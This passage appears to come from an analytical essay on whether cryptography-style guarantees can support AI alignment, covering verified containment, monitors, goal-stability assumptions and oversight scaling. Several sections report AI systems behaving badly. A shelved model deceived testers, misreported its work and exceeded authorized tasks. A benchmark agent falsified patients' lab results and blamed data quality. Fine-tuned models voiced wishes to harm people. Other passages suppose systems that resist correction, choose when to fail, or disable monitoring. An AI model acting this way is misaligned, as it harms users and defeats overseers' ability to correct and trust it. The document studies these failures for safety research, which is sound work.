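- **A safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** provides a proof or a bound on the probability that the system violates the specification, assuming that the world model is correct.

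The framework doesn't require turning the AI into ordinary code, and its guarantee can be a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues thought testing alone could not provide as much confidence as such a guarantee. A self-driving car's safe record, for example, may last only until other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

The world model does much the same job as a cryptographer's threat model, but it is harder to get right. Under the framework's definition, it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and overestimate the danger where it can't be exact. For example, a proof might show that a controller keeps a power grid stable for every pattern of demand between two limits, but someone has to find out from observation whether demand can go outside them. As *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out, developers who learn a world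 model from data must then check that model against reality.

### Verified software around an unverified model

Part of this approach already works for software. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved a property of PocketFlow, a small program that connects a language model to the tools it uses. They treated the model as a source of arbitrary requests from a fixed menu of actions. The proof has three steps:

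1. They define a simplified version of the program and prove that it follows the safety policy at every step, whatever action the model requests.
2. They prove that each step of the detailed version matches a step of the simplified version with the same request.
3. It follows by induction that the detailed version obeys the policy in every run, however long.

Suppose a model may read files in one folder and send email to approved addresses. A proof about the software that handles its requests could show that email never goes anywhere else. More computing power wouldn't help the model, because the proof covers every request it can make. Within the proof's scope, this guarantee is as strong as the one-time pad's, and it needs no assumption about the model's goals.

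Moon and Varshney assume that every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through the verified program, but bugs in the operating system or hardware could let the agent bypass it. They mention Copy Fail, a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. The proof also doesn't cover the meaning of messages, so the agent could still send a lie to an approved address.

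### Is guessing the key the only attack?

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to protect the boundary between an AI and its surroundings. In its main example, an AI drives a car by sending commands to a separate computer. A rule enforcement module on that computer checks each command against rules written by experts and replaces any unacceptable one. For example, it might reduce a steering angle that is too sharp for the car's speed. Digital signatures protect the module and the rules from tampering. A signer signs them with a private key, and the computer checks the signatures with the matching public key before it loads anything.

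Wang and colleagues assume that the AI and the car's controls run on separate devices, that the AI can attack software and networks but not hardware, and that people can write adequate rules. They otherwise assume an extreme adversary that wants a catastrophe, has "infinite intelligence" and knows the complete design. They claim that such an AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key.

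To show that guessing a 256-bit key is hopeless, they imagine eight billion people, each with a 128-core computer, who would need about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years on average to find it. That estimate holds for a cipher with no better attack than trying keys, but their design relies on signatures. Ed25519, one of the signature methods they list, has a 256-bit private key, yet the best published attack needs only about 2¹²⁶ steps. If each step took one processor cycle, the same computers would need around 900 million years, which is still far too long but more than 10³⁸ times faster than guessing keys. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break Ed25519 and the other two methods they list.

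Wang and colleagues add the condition that the underlying hardness assumptions are true. Even then, their conclusion doesn't follow, because an attack can be too slow to count as efficient and still be much faster than trying every key. The assumptions are also unproved, and they offer no protection against an AI with unlimited computing power, which could try every key.

Their formal proof starts from three statements that they call "axiomatic cryptographic theorems":

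| Statement | Problem |
|---|---|
| Each public key matches exactly one private key | In RSA, several private numbers can work with the same public key |
| Checking a signature recovers the signed data | This describes textbook RSA, but a check in Ed25519 returns only yes or no |
| Different inputs never have the same hash, a short fingerprint of a file | A 256-bit hash has only 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and there are more possible files than that |

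Wang and colleagues mention that hash collisions can occur with a tiny probability, but their proof assumes they never do. Cryptographers assume only that nobody can find a collision efficiently, and even this weaker assumption has turned out to be false for some widely used hash functions. Researchers found collisions in MD5 in 2004 and in SHA-1 in 2017.

More careful wording could repair those statements, but the proof also leaves out the attacker. It starts from a signature that the signing terminal made for the genuine module and concludes that the computer must have loaded that module. A forger would supply a different signature, and none of the three statements rules this out. The standard definition of signature security covers this case by letting an adversary see signatures on messages of its choice and then try to forge a new one. Wang and colleagues mention this definition but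 don't use it in the proof. The proof's final step, that every resulting command is acceptable, relies directly on the assumption that people can write adequate rules.

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the code since a person signed it, but the code may still contain mistakes. The prototype uses Linux, so an AI that could find every vulnerability would look for another flaw like Copy Fail in the signed system.

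The experiments tested much weaker threats. A small language model planned routes across grid maps, succeeding 90% of the time on 3 × 3 maps but only 10% on 7 × 7 maps. When the module rejected illegal moves and prompted the model for new ones, its success rate rose to 100% on all map sizes. The computer also blocked altered files from loading and an unauthorized program from reaching the controls. These results suggest the design protects against mistakes and simple tampering, but they don't show whether it would withstand an adversary of unlimited intelligence.

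### A certified DNA synthesizer

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses an AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make its DNA. They argue that a synthesizer that required a proof of safety could stop the attack. The protection would depend on how the specification defines safety.

Suppose the machine must refuse any order that contains a 50-letter stretch from a list taken from known dangerous viruses. An order of 1,000 letters contains 951 stretches of that length. The software can compare each one with the list, and its designers can prove that it starts the chemistry only if none match. This check is a good target for formal proof, and *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, recommends concentrating verification on components of this kind, such as decision logic and emergency shutdown.

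| Event | Does the proof prevent harm? |
|---|---|
| A customer hides a listed stretch in a long, harmless order | Yes, because the software checks every stretch |
| An AI takes over the ordering system and requests a listed virus | Yes, if every order must pass through the check |
| Someone replaces the list with an empty one | Only if the proof also covers changes to the list |
| An AI designs a dangerous sequence unlike anything on the list | No, because the specification refers only to the list |
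| Someone rewires the machine or uses one without the check | No, because the proof covers only this software |
| An AI persuades the people in charge to remove a virus from the list | No, because the change follows the rules |

The proof covers every possible order, including one from a superintelligence. But a capable adversary would choose one of the other routes, and the proof doesn't make those harder.

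The designers could try to close the largest gap by requiring that the DNA be harmless to people. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters, so they couldn't test each one. They would need a model that predicts what a sequence does in a human body.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Critics of formal verification doubt that a sufficiently detailed model of an AI's surroundings will exist soon. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, using a model with two billion atoms. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for years.

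Accurate laws of physics would not be enough either, because a simulation has to start from a description of the body. Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that facts about human cells can't be deduced from physics alone.

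The difficulty is worse when the harm depends on what people believe. Whether a chatbot's answer misleads anyone depends on who reads it and where they repeat it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context.

The critics also point to how engineers use formal verification now. The team behind the Perseverance rover used it to check the design of part of its landing system but didn't prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the failure risk to software. If perfect software removed that fifth and nothing else changed, about 40% of missions would still fail.

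Omohundro has replied that designers can build systems that are easy to verify. He argues that physicists already know the basic laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have reliable models for particular fields, with design rules that experiments support. He also expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce. His critics answer that engineers' models are separate approximations, each suited to a particular use, and that nobody can derive most of them from the basic laws.

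Both sides are right about different cases. A bridge designer can use a rough model safely by overestimating the load. A biologist judging the danger of unfamiliar DNA sequences can't do the same without refusing nearly all of them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots, whose speed limits and permitted areas are easier to specify than the intention behind a new instruction. Even a correct program can act unsafely if its information is wrong, as when a drone's navigation system misreports which side of a boundary it is on.

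Omohundro has also described a narrower aim than the 2023 paper did. He wants to make infrastructure safe from attack by AI, using software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. That is far more achievable than proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. But one critic observed that proving a program resists attack is easier than proving it harms nothing else. A program could send an ordinary series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule that out, its designers would need a model of every system it might contact.

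An AI could also act outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro's long-term design requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before that happens is the most dangerous.

### From a gatekeeper to secure software

The largest practical test of these ideas is in Britain, where the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, first author on the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, originally led it. In early 2024, the plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for allowing powerful AI to act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

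The plan has changed considerably. ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a machine-learning team because it expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. In the May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who now directs the programme, reported that £18 million had moved to tools for formal modelling and proof. She also judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

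There is good evidence that proofs help secure a model's surroundings. In an American military research programme called HACMS, verified components such as the seL4 operating system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But people had to do most of the proofs by hand, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. Some of these projects concern containing AI agents. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027.

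Even if proofs became easier to produce, people would still have to write correct specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. A verifier would then certify that the agent's plan satisfies a requirement nobody intended.

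Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, and the programme funds ways for people and AI to write and review them together. She says the benefit from AI help still depends partly on how aligned and reliable the AI is. A deceptive assistant couldn't get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could help write a specification that omits the harm it intends to cause.

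## Can a claim about a model's goals serve as a hardness assumption?

As proofs become easier to produce, the assumptions behind them matter more. Cryptographers have long argued about what makes an assumption worth relying on, because almost everything they build assumes that certain problems are hard, which nobody has proved. A developer who wants an alignment guarantee might start from the claim "this model has good goals", and the cryptographers' standards help show what that claim lacks.

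### What cryptographers ask of an assumption

Moni Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) gives an example of the circular reasoning that Damgård warned against. Alice has designed a new signature scheme whose security relies on the assumption that someone who has seen many signatures still can't produce another. Bob wonders whether this assumption is any weaker than "this signature scheme is secure".

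Naor states each assumption in terms of the problem size n, the adversary's running time t and its success probability ε, so that assumptions are easier to compare. The factoring assumption is that no algorithm can recover two random n-bit primes from their product within t steps with probability above ε. For example, a designer might assume that no algorithm can factor the product of two random 1,536-bit primes within 2⁸⁰ steps with probability above 2⁻⁴⁰.

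The primes have to be random because no single product is hard for every program to factor. For any particular product, somebody could write a short program that prints its two factors.

Naor also wanted assumptions to be falsifiable, meaning that if one is false, someone should be able to show this by solving a small public challenge whose solution is easy to check. Factoring fits because anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. But if only one product in a million were easy to factor, a single published number would almost never expose the weakness. Naor's challenge therefore lets the solver choose among a large number of products.

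Naor thought a security proof was especially interesting when it would be hard to refute the scheme's security in this way but easy to refute the assumption behind it. In *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) added the principle that an assumption should be independent of the scheme it supports.

Cryptographers don't always meet these standards. Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, complained that many published proofs depend on "ornate and bizarre" problems that few people have studied. Even a well-studied assumption is useful only alongside a judgement about the adversary, as *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) points out. For example, a problem that takes 2⁸⁰ steps to solve doesn't protect against an adversary who can perform 2⁹⁰.

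### Testing the claim about goals

| What cryptographers want | "Factoring is hard" | "This model has good goals" |
|---|---|---|
| An exact statement | Specifies n, t, ε and how to draw the primes | Nobody has defined a goal in terms of a network's parameters |
| A claim about every efficient algorithm | Covers all of them | Covers one program |
| No dependence on the attacker's motives | Holds even if the attacker wants nothing else | Describes the motives themselves |
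| No change as the attacker learns more | A faster method would prove that the claim was always false | More training can make a true claim false |
| A number to raise | The length of the primes | None known |
| A record of public attack | Decades of attempts on published numbers | Each new model starts without one |

The most important difference concerns motives. A hardness assumption limits what an adversary can do, so it protects users even from someone who badly wants to succeed. A claim about a model's goals assumes there is no adversary. If the guarantee is that a model won't secretly work against its developers, this assumption nearly restates the guarantee. Bob had the same worry about Alice's signatures.

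It is also unclear how to state a claim about a model's goals exactly. A network has no labelled place where it stores its goals, so researchers infer them from behaviour, which may be inconsistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected and got a different answer almost every time. Averaging those answers would produce a number, but it is not clear that the number would describe a goal.

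A claim about a model's goals covers only one program, and the developer can study all of it, so in principle the claim is easier to support than a statement about all algorithms. But the undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that the claim can be false of a model without any efficient inspector being able to demonstrate it. No public challenge would reliably expose such a model.

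Cryptographers sometimes make assumptions that nobody can test with a challenge. One of Naor's examples is the assumption that any program able to output two numbers that share a secret exponent must "know" the exponent. This means that for every such program there is another that outputs the exponent as well. To refute the assumption, someone would have to show that some program has no such counterpart. A claim about a model's real goals is similar, because it also concerns what lies behind a program's output. Naor left the exponent assumption outside all three of his categories of falsifiable assumptions. Unlike the claim about goals, though, it is at least an exact statement about every program.

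### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. Some of its answers to questions on unrelated subjects then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. A copy trained on secure code did not show it.

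The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original team selected after seeing the results, but only 6% on 48 questions that it had fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

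GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of 12 openly available models showed it in both of their training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, showed a significant effect in only one run, although the two runs differed only in their random seeds.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the effect comes from training for too long. On average, models had acquired 93% of the coding skill before misalignment appeared, so a developer could stop in time. This is useful advice, but it relies on noticing the problem when it starts. Schreiber and Goldstein scored 720 completions for each model, and even no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.4%.

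Other training data produced the effect in smaller models too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers in Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data were asked questions outside those fields and gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

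In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona", in every emergently misaligned version of GPT-4o they examined. Adding the pattern to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the bad answers, as did fine-tuning them on about 200 harmless examples. Rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect advice also produced emergent misalignment, even without examples to copy. This suggests that narrow training can draw on a character already present in the model.

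How training frames a rewarded behaviour also influences the effect of that reward on a model's other behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those that never learned to cheat did not. But when the training prompts presented cheating as aligned behaviour, the models that cheated ended up about as well aligned as those that never had.

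These are deliberate experiments, and a careful developer would avoid most of the training data they used. The changes also follow some pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Still, the claim "this model has good goals" can become false after fine-tuning on a few thousand examples and true again after a few hundred more. By contrast, no event can make factoring stop being hard, because any fast method someone found would have worked all along.

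### A setback with a new model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

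The same model was better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and having it push through obstacles. That makes it hard to tell whether the model's goals had become worse or it pursued the same goals more persistently. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still has to investigate the cause.

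The press reports contain no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was. They do show that a developer with strong reasons to want an obedient model can train a more capable one that obeys less. Testing caught the problem before release, which supports Barak's expectation that many failures will be visible.

### More computing power, or a larger model

Suppose a developer has good evidence that a model is aligned, then runs the same weights (the model's fixed parameters) with a thousand times as much computing power. The probability of each response to a given input stays the same, so a failure rate measured on some kind of input still applies to that kind. But the model will handle far more inputs. If it fails once in a million tasks and performs 10,000 a day, it will fail about once every hundred days. With a thousand times as many tasks, it would fail about ten times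 a day.

The inputs would also change, because a model that works for longer has to read more of its own earlier output. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of AI agents given long tasks, measured how far they strayed from their assigned goals over more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text). Every agent tended to drift further when the task required it to adapt over a long period and something in its surroundings pushed it towards another goal.

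Newer agents resist goal drift better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models running a simulated hedge fund kept the goal of maximizing profit even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift and failed to correct it, even though their weights and initial instructions hadn't changed.

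Hägele and colleagues asked whether models fail consistently or at random. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has a bias, while one whose wrong answers keep changing has high variance. They split the total error into these two parts:

error = bias² + variance

In the models tested (Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family), the share of error due to variance grew with the length of the reasoning. A larger reasoning budget reduced that share somewhat, as did combining several answers to the same question. Extra computing power could therefore make a model's failures more or less consistent, depending on how the developer uses it.

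Random failures are easier to guard against than a system pursuing a hidden goal, and Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. But they studied tasks with known right answers, which provide little evidence about a system that is hiding its goal.

If the developer trains a successor ten times larger, it may keep none of the old weights, so that only the training recipe carries over. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, a developer who had tested only models of up to 30 billion parameters would have found no consistent effect, but the effect appeared in both runs of Qwen3-235B, which is about eight times larger.

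*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared current models with earlier versions from the same companies. Each model worked through 40 scenarios in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to reach a target. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. The agent reported "data quality" problems and rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25.

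The rate of serious violations rose from one generation to the next in four product families and fell in five. Among the 12 current models, it ranged from 0% to 62.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, but because those runs used only 40 scenarios, the data are consistent with a failure rate of up to 8.81% over similar scenarios. This bound would not apply to the next model.

A cryptographer can handle both changes by adjusting the numbers in the assumption. More computing power raises t, the adversary's running time, and a longer key compensates. The claim about goals contains no t, so nobody can calculate how much weaker it becomes when computing power grows a thousandfold.

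### Other claims to start from

A guarantee could instead start from a claim about something other than goals.

| Candidate assumption | What would refute it | What greater capability does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training comes within a stated margin of the best possible score | Another model that scores higher by more than the margin | A system could hold back during training |
| Human judges are wrong on at most a stated share of questions | A random sample of questions with independently checked answers | A system could steer towards the questions they get wrong |
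| The model lacks a particular ability | One demonstration | It eventually becomes false |
| A measured regularity, such as a scaling law, continues | A new model that departs from it | New models may fall outside the range in which anyone measured it |

Each of these claims is easier to refute than the claim about goals. The first is most like factoring, because a challenger can submit a better model and anyone with access to the training tasks can compare the scores. But many models could achieve the same score and behave differently outside training, so this assumption alone can't support a guarantee.

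It also matters whether the score rewards the right behaviour, because more exact optimization doesn't help if the training data reward something harmful. Zhang and colleagues tried various training schedules to find a solution that fitted their narrow data equally well without the broad misalignment, but didn't find a strong one.

The claim about human judges comes from the work on debate. A commenter on UK AISI's research agenda doubted that "systematic error" is well defined, suggesting that every error would look systematic under a detailed enough model of human judgement. Researchers could avoid that difficulty by limiting only the share of errors, whatever their cause. The limit would still apply only to a particular set of questions and way of asking them, and a more persuasive system might increase the share.

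"The model can't do this" is the claim worded most like a hardness assumption, and developers can test it directly. But a failed attempt may mean only that the testers didn't give the model the right tools, or that the model wasn't trying. The claim also concerns only one model, while factoring is assumed to be hard for every efficient algorithm. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find new vulnerabilities and develop attacks on secure systems without human help. A guarantee that relied on models lacking that ability would already no longer hold.

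The last candidate comes from *A perspective on AI safety*, a short essay that recommends combining the methods of cryptography with what researchers have observed about AI. It proposes taking stable regularities as explicit assumptions, building defences whose guarantees depend on them, and asking attackers to look for violations, which is also the purpose of Naor's challenges. If a defence then fails, researchers can ask whether the defence was faulty or the regularity was false.

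Scaling laws are the best-known regularities of this kind. A model's average prediction error, or loss, falls roughly in proportion to N⁻ᵅ, where N is the number of parameters and α is a measured constant. If α were 0.1, a tenfold larger model would have a loss about 21% lower. But the law describes average performance, so a model could follow it perfectly while behaving badly on one input in a billion. Hägele and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models became more consistent on easy questions, while their errors on the hardest ones tended to become less consistent.

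A regularity about a model's internals might be more useful. The steering experiments on Llama-3.3-70B found a direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponded to honesty. After the harmful financial training, steering the model along the same direction raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4%, above its score before the training. The direction therefore still corresponded to honesty after the model's behaviour had changed. But steering reduced the rate of misaligned answers only from 40.7% to 24.2%, so even if this regularity held in every model, it wouldn't guarantee alignment.

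Training may also break a regularity that developers rely on. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier attempts to penalize misaligned traits during training. In one, the penalty stopped working on a second pass through the data, and in the other, the trait reappeared along different internal directions. The paper's method removes the relevant directions completely instead of penalizing them, and misalignment didn't return on a second pass. Nobody has tested whether the method would work against a system trying to defeat it.

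### Goals that a system protects

Perhaps the experiments show only that today's models have unstable goals. A system with a settled goal would have a reason to preserve it, since a later version with a different goal would stop pursuing the original one. A capable enough system might recognize harmful training data and resist its effects. Its goals could then survive further training and might even carry over to its successors, which would remove one of the main differences between a claim about its goals and a hardness assumption.

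This is a serious possibility, and the growing resistance to drift in recent agents may be an early sign of it. But a stable system would protect bad goals as well as good ones and resist correction, so developers would need to be sure the goals were right before it began to protect them. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that agents' inability to pursue a goal steadily over long tasks currently limits the risks of deception and manipulation. That limit would not apply to a system that reliably kept its goals.

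Knowing that a model's goals are stable also wouldn't let us check what they are. A model protecting good goals and a deceptive model protecting bad ones could behave identically whenever they thought someone was watching.

### A reduction to claims about training

A developer could avoid assuming anything about a model's goals by making assumptions about its training process instead. UK AISI is working towards what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. AISI would combine such a proof with evidence that real training approaches the result the proof describes. It considers experiments on current models too weak for this purpose and thinks full formal verification may be too hard.

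Drawing a random key also corresponds more closely to a training run than to a single finished model. Cryptographers make claims about random keys, and a developer could make claims about the models a training recipe produces with different random seeds. The guarantee would then include the probability of an unlucky run, such as one of the two runs of Llama-3.1-70B.

In cryptography, a reduction turns any successful attack into a solution of a hard problem. Here it would have to turn any model that does the specified harm too often into evidence against one of the stated claims about training. That evidence might be:

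- **a better model**, with a score that beats the trained model by more than the permitted margin;
- **a sample of questions** on which human judges are wrong more often than the assumption allows;
- **a test** that can tell real use from training more reliably than the assumption allows.

If no such evidence could exist, the harmful model could not exist either. The reduction would then meet Naor's standard, because it would base a claim that is very hard to refute on claims that outsiders could try to refute.

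The reduction would also have to state how much error its guarantee allows. If each of the three claims allows an error of one in a thousand and the errors add up, the guarantee could not promise a harm rate below three in a thousand, or 3,000 harmful actions in a million tasks. Cryptographers can make an adversary's chance of success as small as 2⁻⁴⁰ by choosing longer keys, but human judgement is unlikely ever to be that accurate.

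Learning theory usually provides a success rate of 1 − ε over the training questions and treats the failures as randomly scattered, but UK AISI warns that an advanced model might choose which questions to get wrong. If one training question in a thousand concerns something dangerous and the model is allowed to get one in a thousand wrong, it could get every dangerous question wrong and still meet the standard.

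For some mathematical problems, a user can randomize the questions so that a machine gains nothing by choosing its errors carefully. Suppose a machine multiplies any number by 37 and gives the remainder on division by 101, but always gives a wrong answer for one number of its choice. A user who wants the answer for 20 can pick a random number, say 64, and ask about 64 and 84 instead. The correct replies are 45 and 78, and their difference, 33, is the answer for 20. Each question by itself is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so the chance of hitting the machine's bad number is at most 2 in 101, whichever number it chose. Goldwasser and Micali's reduction similarly multiplied the unknown number by a random square.

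Nobody knows how to disguise the question "is this plan safe?" as random questions from the training set. A reduction that covers dangerous cases would need either a way to do that or an assumption strong enough to make it unnecessary. AISI lists a partial substitute, called unexploitable search, among its open problems. If many plans would satisfy a request, this method would make the system choose among them at random, so that it couldn't select one that also served a hidden purpose.

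AISI also suggests a test that resembles a public challenge. One team gives a model bad goals, using any training data and methods it chooses within a limit on computing power. A second team, which doesn't know what the first team did, applies an alignment method, and the test measures how much of the bad behaviour remains. A failure would be strong evidence against the method, but a success would be evidence only that it works on the kinds of goals the first team managed to create, in models no more capable than those it used.

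## What could an alignment guarantee that depends on capability say?

Researchers can test an alignment method only on models that already exist, but developers want to know whether it will work on more capable ones. A guarantee could address this by stating how capable a system it covers. Bellare's concrete security offers a pattern, because its theorems bound an attacker's chance of success in terms of the attacker's running time. For AI, the statement could read:

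*For every system of capability at most k that the process T(k) produces, if assumption A is true, the probability that the system causes harm H is at most e(k), and the safeguards add at most c(k) to its cost.*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| k | The highest capability that the guarantee covers | The system completes half of all tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours |
| T(k) | The training process and safeguards for systems of that capability | A fixed training recipe and a monitor that reads every action |
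| A | The assumptions | Human judges are wrong about at most one action in a thousand |
| H | The harm | The system copies itself to an outside computer within a year |
| e(k) | The highest possible probability of H | One in a million |
| c(k) | The extra cost, compared with the same system without safeguards | 20% more computing power |

In the definition of secure encryption, k is a security parameter that the user raises for more protection. Here k describes the possible adversary, so the guarantee becomes harder to provide as k grows.

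Without c(k), a developer could meet the guarantee by never switching the system on. Training is partly random, so e(k) has to include the probability of an unlucky run.

OpenAI already has a safeguard whose computing requirements depend on model capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company requires automated monitoring of all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. A developer can easily measure the extra computing power, but it is much harder to find out how often a violation gets past the monitors.

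### Four forms of the guarantee

| Form | Systems it covers | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of capability | Every k | A false assumption |
| Ceiling | Every k up to a limit K | A system above K |
| Bounded gap | Any system at most g more capable than its overseer | A system that outgrows its overseer |
| Inductive | Each generation, if the one before it is aligned | One bad generation |

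The one-time pad's guarantee does not depend on the enemy's capability. Moon and Varshney's proof about the software that handles a model's requests comes close, because it holds whatever the model requests. This is possible because the proof defines H narrowly, as the software carrying out a forbidden action. Nobody has a comparable proof for harms that depend on what a system is trying to do.

A cryptographic scheme that relies on a problem taking 2⁸⁰ steps to solve is secure only against adversaries who can't perform that many steps. Cryptographers can raise this limit by choosing a longer key. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model, also works only for models below some level of capability, but developers who rely on one usually don't know what that level is.

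A guarantee that requires only a bounded capability gap between overseers and the systems they oversee would last as long as the two improve together. Prover-estimator debate has such a guarantee, with a gap of about zero, because the estimator needs all the prover's abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which the company would relax as safety techniques and human abilities improve. If people are the overseers and their abilities hardly change, a limit on the gap amounts to a ceiling on AI capability.

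The inductive form divides a large gap in capability into many small ones. People check the first generation themselves, and each generation then checks a slightly more capable successor. If every check were certain to be right, the argument would cover any level of capability, as a proof by induction covers every whole number.

### Small errors over many steps

Real checks can be wrong. Suppose each generation vouches correctly for the next with probability 95%. If the steps are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are not independent, the ten 5% risks could add up to 50%, so the developer can rely on only a 50% chance that all ten are correct. For a 99% chance, each step must be correct with probability about 99.9%.

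Cryptographers also use long chains of steps in their proofs. Goldwasser and Micali's proof changes one message into another a bit at a time, and the attacker's advantage may grow slightly at each step. If each of 1,000 steps adds at most 2⁻⁸⁰, the total is still below 2⁻⁷⁰, but nobody knows how to make the error in an alignment check that small.

A misaligned generation might also deliberately approve a successor that shares its hidden goal, and that successor would then check the next one. A failure at the third step would therefore make the remaining seven checks useless, even if an aligned system would have done each of them reliably.

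### Who chooses which decisions go wrong?

A failure rate of 10⁻⁶ allows about 1,000 failures over 10⁹ decisions. How much harm they do depends on which decisions they affect. Suppose 500 of the billion decisions would each let the system disable its own monitoring. If failures occur at random, the chance that at least one affects those 500 decisions is about 1 in 2,000. A capable system that chose when to fail could fail on all 500 and stay within the permitted rate.

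In a security game, the bound on the adversary's advantage covers the adversary's best choices. An alignment guarantee can do the same if e(k) limits the probability that the harm happens even once. If decisions fail with an average probability r, the chance of at least one failure in N decisions is at most N × r, even if the failures are correlated. Using this bound to keep that chance below 1% over a billion decisions requires r to be below 10⁻¹¹. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10¹¹ tests without a failure, or more than nine years at a thousand tests a second. A system that recognized the tests could also pass them all and still fail in deployment.

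UK AISI suggests averaging over many of a model's outputs, so that no single response takes effect alone. This works well against random lapses. If a model lies in 10% of its answers to a yes-or-no question, and the lies are independent, the majority of 25 answers is wrong about one time in six million. But if the model lies every time it sees that question, the majority is always wrong. AISI also proposes continuing to train the model while it is in use, which could correct dishonesty that appears only after release. It acknowledges that this isn't enough where a single dishonest output could cause serious harm.

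### Measuring how oversight scales

A developer who wanted to use a bounded gap would need to know how fast oversight fails as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) with games between language models. In each game, the Guard acts as the overseer and the Houdini tries to defeat it. Every model played both roles against the other models.

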